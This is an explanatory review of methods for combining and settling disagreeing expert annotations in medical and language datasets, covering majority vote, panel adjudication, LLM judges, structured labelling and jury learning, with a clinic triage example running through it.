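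To test aggregation on human experts, researchers need the experts' separate labels and a reference from another source. Most medical datasets contain only one of the two. *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides both for 446 microscope images of cells. Four pathologists, each with over ten years' experience, separately drew a box around every object of interest and gave it one of 34 diagnostic categories. A senior pathologist then reviewed all 14,579 boxes and produced a reference set of 6,402 objects.

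Majority vote got 90.3% of the categories right and Dawid–Skene 89.3%. Four other methods, all more complicated than counting votes, scored between 85.5% and 89.6%. Si and colleagues suggest that modelling annotators' errors gains little when every annotator is an expert.

The size of the error tables may be another reason. With 34 categories, each table has 34 × 33 = 1,122 free entries, and each pathologist drew about 3,600 boxes on average, so many entries must be estimated from a few boxes or none. Dawid–Skene would be much better suited to a clinic with two labels and a few thousand messages, so this result is a weak reason for such a clinic to stick with majority vote.

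The reference may also favour the majority. The senior pathologist saw the four colleagues' labels before deciding, and could well have been swayed towards a label that three of them had chosen. Si and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one expert may introduce bias.

The accuracy figures also leave out the most common disagreements. They cover only objects that a method had located correctly, so they don't show how often a method missed an object or included one that the senior pathologist rejected. Only 11% of the cells had boxes from all four pathologists, and 35% had a box from just one. Voting on a category can't settle whether a cell that three experts left unmarked should have a box.

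### Choosing annotators whose labels a model can learn

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) reports a much worse result from majority vote. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's ratings and another on the majority rating for each case.

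The models were tested on 2,600 records from a different dataset. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour (correct answer A) and half from patients who died within the hour (correct answer E). The consultants' models disagreed widely, with an average kappa of 0.255. The majority-vote model had an F1 of 0.254, which as calculated here is the share of answers it got right.

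Sylolypavan and colleagues then selected consultants by *learnability*, which is how well a model trained on a consultant's ratings reproduces them. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. The researchers trained a new model on the majority rating of only the consultants who scored above 0.7. It reached 0.438 on the outside records and beat almost all the individual consultants' models. They recommend checking learnability before taking any vote.

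Leaving out consultants who rate similar patients differently from one hour to the next is sensible, because it removes noisy labels that no model can reproduce. The method also compares annotators with themselves, so unlike Dawid–Skene, it doesn't penalise a good annotator for disagreeing with the rest.

But judgements can be easy to learn and still be wrong. A model could learn to perfectly imitate a consultant who rated every patient A. On these records, that model would be right half the time, which beats the 0.438 of the selected group. Selecting by learnability could also exclude the better nurse in the clinic. A model can easily pick up the rule of a nurse who always dismisses dizziness, but a nurse who weighs the near-fall, the new tablets and the man's age is harder to imitate, especially if some of what she considers isn't in the message.

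The study's own figures are mixed on this point. Across the eleven consultants, learnability correlated at 0.51 with success on the outside records. With five hours of readings per patient instead of one, the correlation was 0.64 under a strict rule for turning ratings into predictions of discharge or death, and −0.51 under a more lenient rule. The selected group still did better than the full group under both rules, though only slightly under the lenient one.

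The test is a doubtful measure of who was right. The consultants had judged how ill a patient was, not what would happen in the next hour, and a rating of D for a patient who then died counted as an error. Consultants who often used A and E had an advantage over those who preferred the middle of the scale. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that 60 cases are few, that most of their models performed poorly, and that their proposal needs a larger trial.

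Two of the consultants whose ratings were easiest to model show the limits of any such calculation. One put two of the 60 cases in the middle category and six in the most severe, while the other put 22 in the middle and one in the most severe. A model could reproduce each consultant's ratings well, but the two models had a kappa of only 0.27 with each other on the outside records. The consultants may have disagreed about the patients, or they may have agreed and understood the letters differently. Their ratings don't show which, but a short conversation between them probably would.

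## Settling disagreements by discussion or by a further judge

Adjudication can uncover why people disagree, because they give their reasons, but it costs more per item than counting votes. Unlike people who vote separately, people who exchange reasons influence one another, so their final agreement no longer amounts to several independent opinions.

### One dispute, step by step

Suppose the clinic has its two nurses discuss the dizzy man's message before it calls in the doctor. The procedure has six steps:

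1. Each nurse labels the message without seeing the other's label.
2. The tool compares the two labels and finds a conflict.
3. Each nurse gives a reason, if possible by citing the clinic's guidelines. The first cites a rule that falls and near-falls are urgent. The second cites a rule that common side effects are not.
4. Each reads the other's reason and labels the message again.
5. The exchange stops when the labels match or after a set number of rounds. If the nurses still disagree, the clinic can ask the doctor to rule or leave the dispute open.
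6. The clinic stores the first labels, the reasons and the outcome, even if the outcome is "unresolved".

Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of chest x-ray algorithms for cancers of the chest and found that 37% did not fully report how they had established the right answers.

The second step misses any error that both nurses made in the same way, because nobody discusses those messages. *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, a study of children's chest x-rays in Kenya, reduced this problem by sending its arbitration panel a random 13% of the images on which the two main readers agreed, as well as every image on which they disagreed. By contrast, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an algorithm that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It accepted the shared answer as correct whenever the algorithm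 and the radiologist's report agreed, so any clot that both missed counted as a correct answer for both.

### Live panels, written exchange and senior rulings

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tried several formats before settling on one. They first put three sleep technologists in a hospital room with a shared screen. The technologists mostly discussed the labelling guidelines, but they also joked about one another's grading styles, and the members who were most dominant or seemed most expert sometimes swayed the result. A video call with a moderator had much the same problem and was hard to schedule.

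The researchers then moved the discussion to a website where experts wrote under pseudonyms, one at a time, whenever it suited them. In a pilot, the comments were short, mostly about the guidelines and generally free of personal remarks. The pilot wasn't a controlled comparison with the live sessions, both of which involved the same three people. Live discussion may also have advantages that the website lacked. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which crowd workers who could argue in real time gained accuracy beyond what an earlier system without live discussion had achieved.

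A senior expert's ruling is simpler, and it always produces an answer. In the blood-clot study, two doctors reviewed the cases on which the algorithm and the report differed, and a third, a specialist with over ten years' experience, decided when those two disagreed. But the reference for the hardest cases then depends on one person's judgement, and in this study that person could see the algorithm's output. *Thomson* (2026) recommends a workflow for expert labelling that combines discussion with a ruling. Annotators first try to reconcile their labels, and a neutral expert settles the deadlocks so that they don't go to "whoever argues longer".

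### Disputes over 30 seconds of sleep

The main study by Schaekermann and colleagues used the pseudonymous website for sleep staging. In this task, technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and label each one as wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep or one of three other stages. The researchers recruited 36 experts, split them into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording.

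The experts first labelled their whole recording alone. Then each panel member in turn reviewed every disputed window, saw the others' latest labels and reasons, chose a label and cited at least one of 36 guideline rules to support it. A companion paper, *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), gives an example. One expert labels a window "wake", citing a rule about windows that lack a certain brain rhythm but contain eye blinks, and rates the blinks as "likely". The other labels it as light sleep, citing a rule for windows in which weaker, more mixed activity replaces that rhythm for more than half the time. Anyone who reads both reasons knows to check the window for blinks.

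The experts disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). After three rounds, the panels had resolved 2,876 of these (63%), raising full agreement from 56% of all windows to 84%. Each expert had only one review, so the first to review never answered the other two's arguments. A longer exchange might have resolved more.

Schaekermann and colleagues then estimated what made a dispute more likely to arise, and what made it more likely to last. In the table, 2.0 means that a factor doubled the odds and 0.5 means that it halved them:

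| Factor | Odds of a dispute | Odds that a dispute stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members differed in experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| They lived in different places | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| They differed in credentials | no clear effect | 0.4 |
| They used different signal filters | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Patient had Parkinson's disease | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Patient had Alzheimer's disease | 1.3 | no clear effect |
| Patient had sleep apnoea | no clear effect | 0.6 |
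| Brain-wave signal was complex overall | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The finding about signal filters is the most practical. Experts who display the same recording with different filters will argue about different pictures, and a panel can agree on the filters before the discussion. The rows on experience, location, credentials and illness are much less certain than they look, because the analysis treats the windows as thousands of separate observations, while these factors vary only between 12 panels and 12 patients.

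The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement about a particular feature of the signal. When only some panel members cited slow brain waves, for instance, the odds that the dispute stayed open were over 160 times higher. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that the structure of the disagreement explains its persistence better than the experts' backgrounds do. That is plausible, but the association is partly built into the form, which required experts to cite a rule that supported their label. Experts who ended on different labels would therefore usually have cited different features.

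Adjudication also significantly reduced the overall share of sleep labelled REM, a figure that doctors use. Changes ranged from a drop of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. The experts said they trusted the discussed version more than their first one, but they had helped to make it, and the study had no outside evidence of which version was more accurate.

### Two panels with the same x-rays

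Researchers can partly test a panel's labels by checking whether a second panel produces the same ones. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) did this for six findings on 1,100 chest x-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. They divided nine radiologists into two groups and drew a panel of three from each group for every image, so six people read each one. The radiologists first labelled the images individually, then each panel discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any that remained.

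Duggan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. They compared two single readers, then two panels whose labels they combined in three ways: by majority vote, by counting a finding as present if any reader had marked it, and by discussion.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
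| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule (a small spot) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority vote beat single readers on all six findings. Discussion clearly beat majority vote on only two, fractures and fluid.

Fractures are easy to overlook but hard to deny once somebody points them out. In the first group, every disputed fracture was eventually judged "present". But the rule of accepting a fracture if even one reader reports it did just as well without discussion. For fluid, the radiologists could all see the same faint marks but disagreed about how much was abnormal, so they had to discuss where to set the threshold. Discussion also let one person bring new evidence. On one image, two of three radiologists thought the heart was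 normal in size until the third measured it.

The clinic's disputes probably divide in the same way. If the second nurse missed the words "nearly fell", the first can settle the matter by pointing them out. If both read the words but disagree about how serious a near-fall is, they need a definition.

Two rounds of discussion resolved 88% of disagreements within the panels, but did not always bring the two panels closer together. On nodules, agreement between the panels fell slightly after discussion because one panel more often settled on "maybe", which counted as "present" in the analysis. On one image with possible air around the lung, the two panels reached opposite answers after discussion, and anyone who saw only one panel's consensus would not have known about the conflict.

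### Adjudicated labels in a model's development

The effort of adjudication is easier to justify if it leads to a better model. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied this for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye on a five-step scale, first alone, and then discussed every disagreement until they all agreed.

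On the 1,813 usable test images, discussion changed 113 of the grades that a majority vote would have given, 97 of them to a more severe grade. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases that the panel finally judged moderate or worse (11.9%). These figures treat the panel's final grade as correct, so they can't show that discussion brought the grades closer to the truth. But the kinds of mistakes suggest that it often did. When a specialist examined why the majority vote of three other eye doctors differed from the panel, the most common reason was that the doctors had missed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The next most common was confusion over image artefacts, which dust on the lens can cause.

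Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of a model against both references. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Here "diseased" means moderate or worse:

| Reference | Original model | Same model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

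The original model looked better against the majority vote than against the adjudicated grades, so the weaker reference hid some of the improvement. The difference was larger for milder disease. Sharper images raised the AUC by only about one point against the majority vote, but by about three points, from 0.952 to 0.984, against the adjudicated grades. This is probably because the tiny bulges took up a pixel or less in the original images, so the model couldn't detect them, and the majority vote often missed them too. A developer who relied on the majority vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worthwhile.

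The panel adjudicated only 3,737 of the development images, equal to about 0.22% of the training set. Krause and colleagues used these images to choose settings such as image size, not to train the model, and they credit them with a substantial improvement in its performance. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because the final model also had more training data and a newer design, and nobody built the same model with settings chosen using majority-vote labels. It is safer to conclude that a clinic able to adjudicate a few hundred messages should adjudicate those it uses to compare models.

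### Learning from other people's arguments

A discussion also leaves a record of the participants' reasons, which may help people who weren't there. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* with ten eye-care professionals who had less retinal training than the specialists who held the discussions.

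All ten labelled 36 difficult retinal images for four diseases, then reviewed their mistakes against the specialists' answers. One group saw only those answers, and the other also read what the specialists had written while settling each case. Both groups then labelled 36 new images. The specialists had disagreed on each of these for the same reason they had disagreed on one of the first 36.

In 49% of the cases they reviewed, those who had read the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the answer, compared with 18% in the other group. On the new images, they improved significantly more than the other group on one disease, a blocked retinal artery. Their accuracy on it rose by 10.6 percentage points, to 93%, while the other group's rose by 1.7 points. The groups didn't differ detectably on the other three diseases.

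One significant result among four is weak evidence. If the discussions had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant about 19% of the time. The study does support the narrower claim that reasons give people information that a label doesn't. Readers of the discussions also became less confident and found the new cases harder, and they were no more likely to agree with the answers. Perhaps they had learned that specialists argue about such images too. Reading the discussions could be useful in a clinic whose new nurses are overconfident.

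### A language model as the judge

Adjudication requires experts' time above all, so some teams now have a language model decide instead. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) describe a pipeline that does this in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*. They needed reference answers to test a system that extracts details, such as who may take part, from the plans of 23 clinical trials.

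Each detail had three candidate answers, one from a human annotator and two from language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3. A newer model, GPT-5, received the full trial plan and the candidates in random order, with their sources hidden. It chose one or wrote its own, justified its decision and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts then split the 40 lowest-confidence decisions between them and confirmed 35. Both experts also checked 24 decisions drawn at random from the rest and confirmed all of them.

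The random sample is the best part of this design because it is the only check on the decisions GPT-5 was confident about. But it is too small to support Babaeipour and colleagues' conclusion that their reference is about as accurate as one that two people produce independently. If GPT-5 were wrong on 10% of those decisions, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. Babaeipour and colleagues also did not compare the pipeline with two independent human annotators. The experts seem to have reviewed GPT-5's decisions instead of answering first, so its answers may have swayed them. The researchers work for the company that makes the extraction system.

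Choosing cases for review by the model's stated confidence is better than choosing them at random, but perhaps not by enough. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, 2026) compared ways of choosing cases in a simulation with 136 cancer patients. A model had to identify where one course of treatment ended and the next began, and clinicians had already settled the answers. To reduce the remaining error to 5%, people would have had to review 82% of patients if they were chosen at random, 62% if chosen by the model's stated confidence, and 45% if chosen by the team's own method, which draws on evidence from clinicians.

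How well a model judges compared with experts depends heavily on the question. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reached an accuracy of 0.68 when it adjudicated deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease in clinical trials, while human experts often exceed 90%. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that a specialised model outperformed human adjudicators on accounts of 1,046 phone calls with trial patients. That model had to establish facts such as whether a patient had died, gone into hospital or taken a medicine. People usually state such facts outright on a call, whereas determining a cause of death takes more judgement. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might do much better.

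A clinic most needs an adjudicator when people disagree, which seems to be when models match people least. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation. With a two-way rating, a model judge's agreement with the people's most common answer was 0.93 when all five had agreed, 0.80 when three or four had, and about 0.76 when only two had. Some decline is inevitable, because an answer that only two of five people chose is a poor target. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) proposes the fairer standard of comparing the model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

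Having models debate doesn't reproduce an expert panel's conclusions either. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models that started from the experts' own labels and debated reached the experts' consensus in only 52% of cases. Giving each model a persona based on one of the experts lowered this to 48%. Labels from the same model under different personas resembled each other more than labels from different models under the same persona, so a panel made of one model with several personas mostly repeats the same opinion.

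A model can also return an answer that nobody proposed. This happened in a third of the outputs on one task in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026), where the model reread the source text before deciding. Such an answer is useful if all the annotators missed something, but no person has considered it yet, so these cases are good candidates for human review.

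*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) objects to the common practice of checking a model judge against people once and then relying on the model alone. It recommends using experts' ratings of a sample as the main measurement and the model's cheaper ratings to supplement them. A clinic that uses a model to settle disagreements between its nurses could follow this advice by having the doctor decide a random sample of them each month without seeing the model's answers.

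### Consensus as evidence of truth

A panel's consensus is usually called a reference standard. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, cites a definition of a reference standard as "the best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present. The best available method can still be wrong, though people often treat consensus as the truth. Consensus is good evidence when people reach it because somebody pointed to a fracture or measured a heart, but they can also reach it for reasons that have little to do with the image.

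One problem with discussion is that people may defer to a senior colleague. If three nurses each label 80% of messages correctly and err independently, their majority vote is right on about 90%. If they instead discuss every dispute and the two junior nurses always give way to the senior one, they will agree on every message but be right on only 80%. The labels then look more certain but are less accurate, and the clinic can discover this only if it kept the nurses' labels from before the discussion.

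Schaekermann and colleagues and Duggan and colleagues both used anonymity to counter deference. Anonymity hides rank but not confidence or skill in argument. In the sleep study, panels with mixed credentials resolved more of their disputes even though nobody could see anyone's credentials. Perhaps the less qualified members were more willing to change their minds, but with so few panels the difference may be due to chance. Comparing two panels with different senior members would also reveal a leader's personal quirks, because the panels would disagree.

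Anonymity does less to reduce the pressure to agree. The sleep technologists could see how many votes each label had, and the procedure closed a case only when everybody agreed. Someone tired of a dispute can end it by giving in, even anonymously. A second panel can reveal such arbitrary agreements, as it did with the x-ray that two panels settled in opposite ways. A simpler precaution is to let panels stop without agreeing. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends structured discussion over simple majority voting, but also recommends recording a lasting disagreement as clinical uncertainty rather than forcing a consensus.

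Neither remedy deals with shared training. In the study of empathic communication, one of the three experts had trained with another, so some of their agreement may come from that training. A panel can also develop habits of its own. Krause and colleagues' specialists settled many disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions than the official ones, and another panel might have chosen different definitions. Agreement between two panels shows that their labels are reproducible, but the labels can still be wrong. If all six of the clinic's panel members learned on the same ward to dismiss dizziness, both panels will make the same mistake.

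Recruiting the second panel from another hospital would help, but outside evidence is better where it exists. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans, which show much more than an x-ray, to decide whether each abnormality was present. The readers then judged separately whether it was visible on the x-ray. That second judgement still needed a consensus, so the scans reduced but did not remove the reliance on opinion.

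Money and time limit the use of these methods. The sleep study paid each expert $112.50 to label a night and review the disputes, or about 39 cents per window for a panel of three. A second panel would have doubled that. Discussing cases in writing avoids the need for meetings, but everyone still has to reread the case. At the clinic, where two nurses disagreed on 100 of 1,000 messages, three people spending two minutes each on every dispute would need ten hours a week between them. If they resolved the same share of disputes as the sleep technologists, 37 of the 100 messages would still have no agreed label.

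## When there is no single right label

Nurses can label a message differently for at least four reasons, and discussion helps with only some of them. The clinic's panel couldn't settle 37 messages, but that doesn't necessarily mean the discussion went badly.

### Four messages, four causes

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip. For example, two nurses label a message in which a patient asks for a repeat prescription and adds in the last line that his left arm has been numb since breakfast. One nurse marks the message urgent. The other stops reading after the prescription request and marks it not urgent, but she would change her label if she saw the message again.

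Sometimes people disagree about a message because it leaves out a fact they need. For example, a patient writes that she took two of her new tablets by mistake this morning. One nurse assumes they are vitamins, and the other assumes they are a heart drug. The nurses could settle the disagreement by checking the patient's file, but not by discussing the message, because both are guessing.

In other cases the category is unclear. On Wednesday, a woman writes that her epilepsy tablets will run out on Friday. Both nurses read her message correctly, but one thinks "urgent" means the patient is in danger now, and the other thinks it means the clinic has to act today. The dispute over the dizzy man was similar, because each nurse cited one of the clinic's rules and the two rules conflict.

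People can also disagree about a label because their values differ. A man of 88 writes that he has stopped taking his heart tablets, knows what may happen and doesn't want anybody to talk him out of it. One nurse would phone him today because he could die. Another thinks he is entitled to refuse treatment and that an alarmed call from a stranger would pressure him. The nurses agree on the facts and on what "urgent" means for everyone else.

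| Cause | Remedy | What adjudication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show the nurse the message again | Little that a second look wouldn't |
| Missing information | Check the file or ask the patient | Nothing, unless a panel member knows the fact |
| Unclear category | Define the category or split it | A lot, if the ruling becomes a rule |
| Difference of values | Have somebody with authority decide, and record the dissent | The reasons on each side, but no proof that either is wrong |

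Real disputes often have more than one of these causes. If the nurses learned from a phone call that the 88-year-old man was severely depressed, they might stop disagreeing, which would suggest that missing information was part of the problem.

In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues recorded three sleep technologists discussing 30 disputed windows of sleep to look for causes of disagreement. Two causes came up most often. Some windows contained more than one sleep stage, and the technologists disagreed about which one dominated. They had also set their displays to different scales, which caused the same kind of trouble as using different signal filters. A written rule could settle the disputes about which stage dominated.

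The technologists could have declared a window irresolvable, but they agreed on a label for all 30. Their agreement doesn't prove that every window had one right label. Schaekermann and colleagues suspect that in some windows the brain is partway between two stages, but the labelling scheme requires experts to choose one.

### Separating errors from real differences

A clinic can't tell from two conflicting labels alone why they conflict, so it needs more information to choose the right remedy. One method is to ask annotators for their reasons and then ask all of them to judge those reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called VariErr that Weber-Genzel and colleagues built this way. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose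 more than one label, and they explained each choice. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 labels, including their own, made sense given its explanation.

If an annotator rejects her own label on a second look, it was probably a slip. If she stands by it and others accept her explanation, the sentences probably allow more than one reading. The nurse who missed the numb arm would withdraw her label, but the two nurses who disagree about the 88-year-old man would both keep theirs.

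The second round takes a lot of work, since four people made 7,732 judgements about 500 items. It also can't expose a mistake when the person who made it sincerely believes the answer is right. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile argue for keeping disagreement in datasets, but they list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem and leave undecided whether it can always be done.

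### Categories that change during labelling

When a category is unclear, even one person's labels can conflict. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term *concept evolution* for the way people's idea of a category changes as they label. For example, a nurse may begin the morning thinking that "urgent" means danger. After reading three messages from patients about to run out of medicine, she may decide to count those as urgent too, so that her earlier labels no longer match her later ones.

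Experts change their labels too. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a talk covering the same research, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. For six of the nine, the changes went too much in one direction to be random, which suggests that they had moved the boundary of the category and weren't just being careless.

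*Structured labelling* lets people group the cases they hesitate over. In Amershi's example, a person is sorting web pages by whether they are about cats. The usual tool offers "cat" and "not cat". The structured tool also lets her create named groups within each label, such as "lions" or "cat posters". If she later decides that lions count as cats, she can move the whole group at once. Another version of the tool suggests a group for each new page and shows similar pages.

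In a controlled study, people who used structured labelling revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than people who used the usual tool. Frequent revision is a good sign, because it means people applied their new idea of the category to pages they had already labelled.

Structured labelling helps one person whose idea of a category is changing. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) extended the approach to crowds of paid workers who start with different ideas. They did so because complete instructions are very hard to write, even for simple categories, and the usual quality checks can penalise honest workers who interpreted vague instructions reasonably.

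Revolt therefore treats disagreement as a sign that the instructions are incomplete. Several workers label each item, and items they agree on need no more work. For the rest, workers explain their labels and sort the items into groups of similar cases. The person who asked for the labels then decides where each group belongs. At the clinic, workers might put 40 messages in a group called "medicine runs out within three days", and a doctor could settle them all with one decision.

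Postponing the decision takes more work at first, because workers have to write explanations and form groups. But the clinic can reuse the groups if it later changes its decision. Revolt forms groups only where workers disagree, so it misses an ambiguity that everyone resolves the same way. Park and colleagues (2024) later built DynamicLabels, a tool that also lets the crowd propose new labels. In a study with 16 participants, it helped model builders spot conflicts and borderline cases they might have overlooked.

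### Criteria that change after people see outputs

People who grade a model's outputs change their standards in the same way. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Each practitioner chose criteria and graded some outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, the tool generated several checks and kept the one that best matched the grades.

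As the practitioners graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added others. Several went back to change earlier grades. One who graded outputs before choosing criteria said that grading first revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who chose criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

A sample of nine can't show how common drift is, and the models in the study are old. But the drift comes from the graders, so it would remain with a better model. People discover some of their criteria by looking at outputs, so a team that writes its criteria and labels its data before looking at any outputs is likely to miss some. Changing a criterion doesn't always improve it, though, since some reviewers may relax one just because the model keeps failing it.

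When the criteria change, labels made under the old ones may need changing too. Suppose the clinic gets 40 messages a month from patients about to run out of an essential medicine. For three months the nurses mark these "not urgent", and then the clinic decides that they are urgent. After one more month, the training data contain 120 such messages with the old label and 40 with the new one. A model that learned from this mixture would score similar messages at about 40/160, or 0.25. This is below the clinic's threshold of 0.5, so the model would keep marking them "not urgent".

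Relabelling every message would take 400 hours at two minutes each. If the nurses had put these messages in a named group, they could check just the 120 old ones in four hours. Without groups, somebody has to search the text, and a search for "run out" would miss a patient who is "down to the last two". The clinic also needs to relabel its blind sample, or it will count a model's answers as wrong when they follow the new rule.

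### Training on the split instead of the winner

Definitions don't settle disagreements that come from different values. Developers used to take a majority vote or drop the item. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes an earlier contest in learning from disagreement, mentions work from 2009 that used disagreement to find unclear items and exclude them. Excluding hard items from a test makes models look better than they are. Several newer methods keep the disagreement instead.

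One method is to train on the distribution of labels. Suppose three of five nurses mark a message urgent. A majority vote turns this into "urgent", and training pushes the model's score towards 1. With the distribution as its target, training instead minimises

loss = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's score for "urgent". The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, the share of nurses who chose that label. The easiest way to do this, as Cabitza and colleagues note, is to put five copies of the message in the training data, three labelled "urgent" and two "not urgent".

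A score of 0.6 then means that about 60% of nurses are predicted to call the message urgent, and no longer that the patient has a 60% chance of being in danger. The clinic's rule of phoning whenever the probability exceeds 10% was based on the chance of danger. If the clinic applied that rule to shares of nurses, it would phone the 88-year-old man whenever more than one nurse in ten wanted to.

A handful of labels also gives a poor estimate of how opinions are distributed. If 20% of all nurses would mark a message urgent, a group of five will all mark it "not urgent" about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For a group of 12, the figure is about 7%. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators for two-way labels, though their related aim is to make a majority statistically convincing. Few clinics could have 12 nurses label every message.

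A distribution of labels doesn't show who disagreed. Two messages can each split the nurses three to two, one because the emergency nurses see a danger that the others don't, and the other because everybody was guessing. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) proposes a second method, predicting each annotator's label separately. The developers can still combine the predictions into one label or a distribution, but they can also see which annotators a decision would overrule.

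### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict how individual annotators would label something, somebody can choose whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that allows this and tested it on toxic online comments. The user sets the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit, predicts how each would label a new comment, and combines the predictions into a decision. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and shows how many would have decided differently. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

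Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. Compared with the annotators in the original dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. On a numerical toxicity scale, the system's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. Newer language models outperform the systems behind these scores, but people have yet to settle who should sit on the jury.

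The change in 14% of decisions shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because the method assumes that no neutral standard exists. The method also needs enough data about each group. If the juries had 31.5 times the original share of non-binary members, the original share was at most about 3%, so the model had much less data for predicting those jurors' judgments.

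At the clinic, a jury of palliative-care nurses might decide not to phone the 88-year-old man, while a jury of emergency nurses might decide to phone him. The clinic would still have to choose between the juries, but at least the choice would be visible. Under a majority vote, the result depends on who happened to be labelling that week, and people may not notice that a choice was made.

### How well models predict disagreement

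Leonardelli and colleagues organised the 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest, in which fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. The table gives results for the second task, next to a baseline that always predicts the most common answer.

| What annotators judged | Annotators | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
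|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| How sarcastic a reply is (1 to 6) | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| How one sentence bears on another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (−5 to 5) | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |

For irony and sentence pairs, the error is the share of yes-or-no choices the system got wrong. For the two rating scales, it is the average distance between the system's answer and the annotator's, as a share of the whole scale, so 8.0% is less than one point out of ten.

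The systems did well when the same four people had labelled everything and explained their labels. When hundreds of annotators judged irony, the best system beat the baseline by only 2.7 percentage points, and no other team's system was significantly better than the baseline. Predicting the distribution of irony labels went somewhat better. The best system's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

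The three teams that ranked highest overall first predicted each annotator's labels, then derived the distribution from those predictions. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many examples of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. These examples helped a lot, but adding the annotator's age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, did get better results by including annotators' nationality and ethnicity. The winner's result suggests that, in a clinic, a nurse's past labels would predict her judgement better than her job title or age would.

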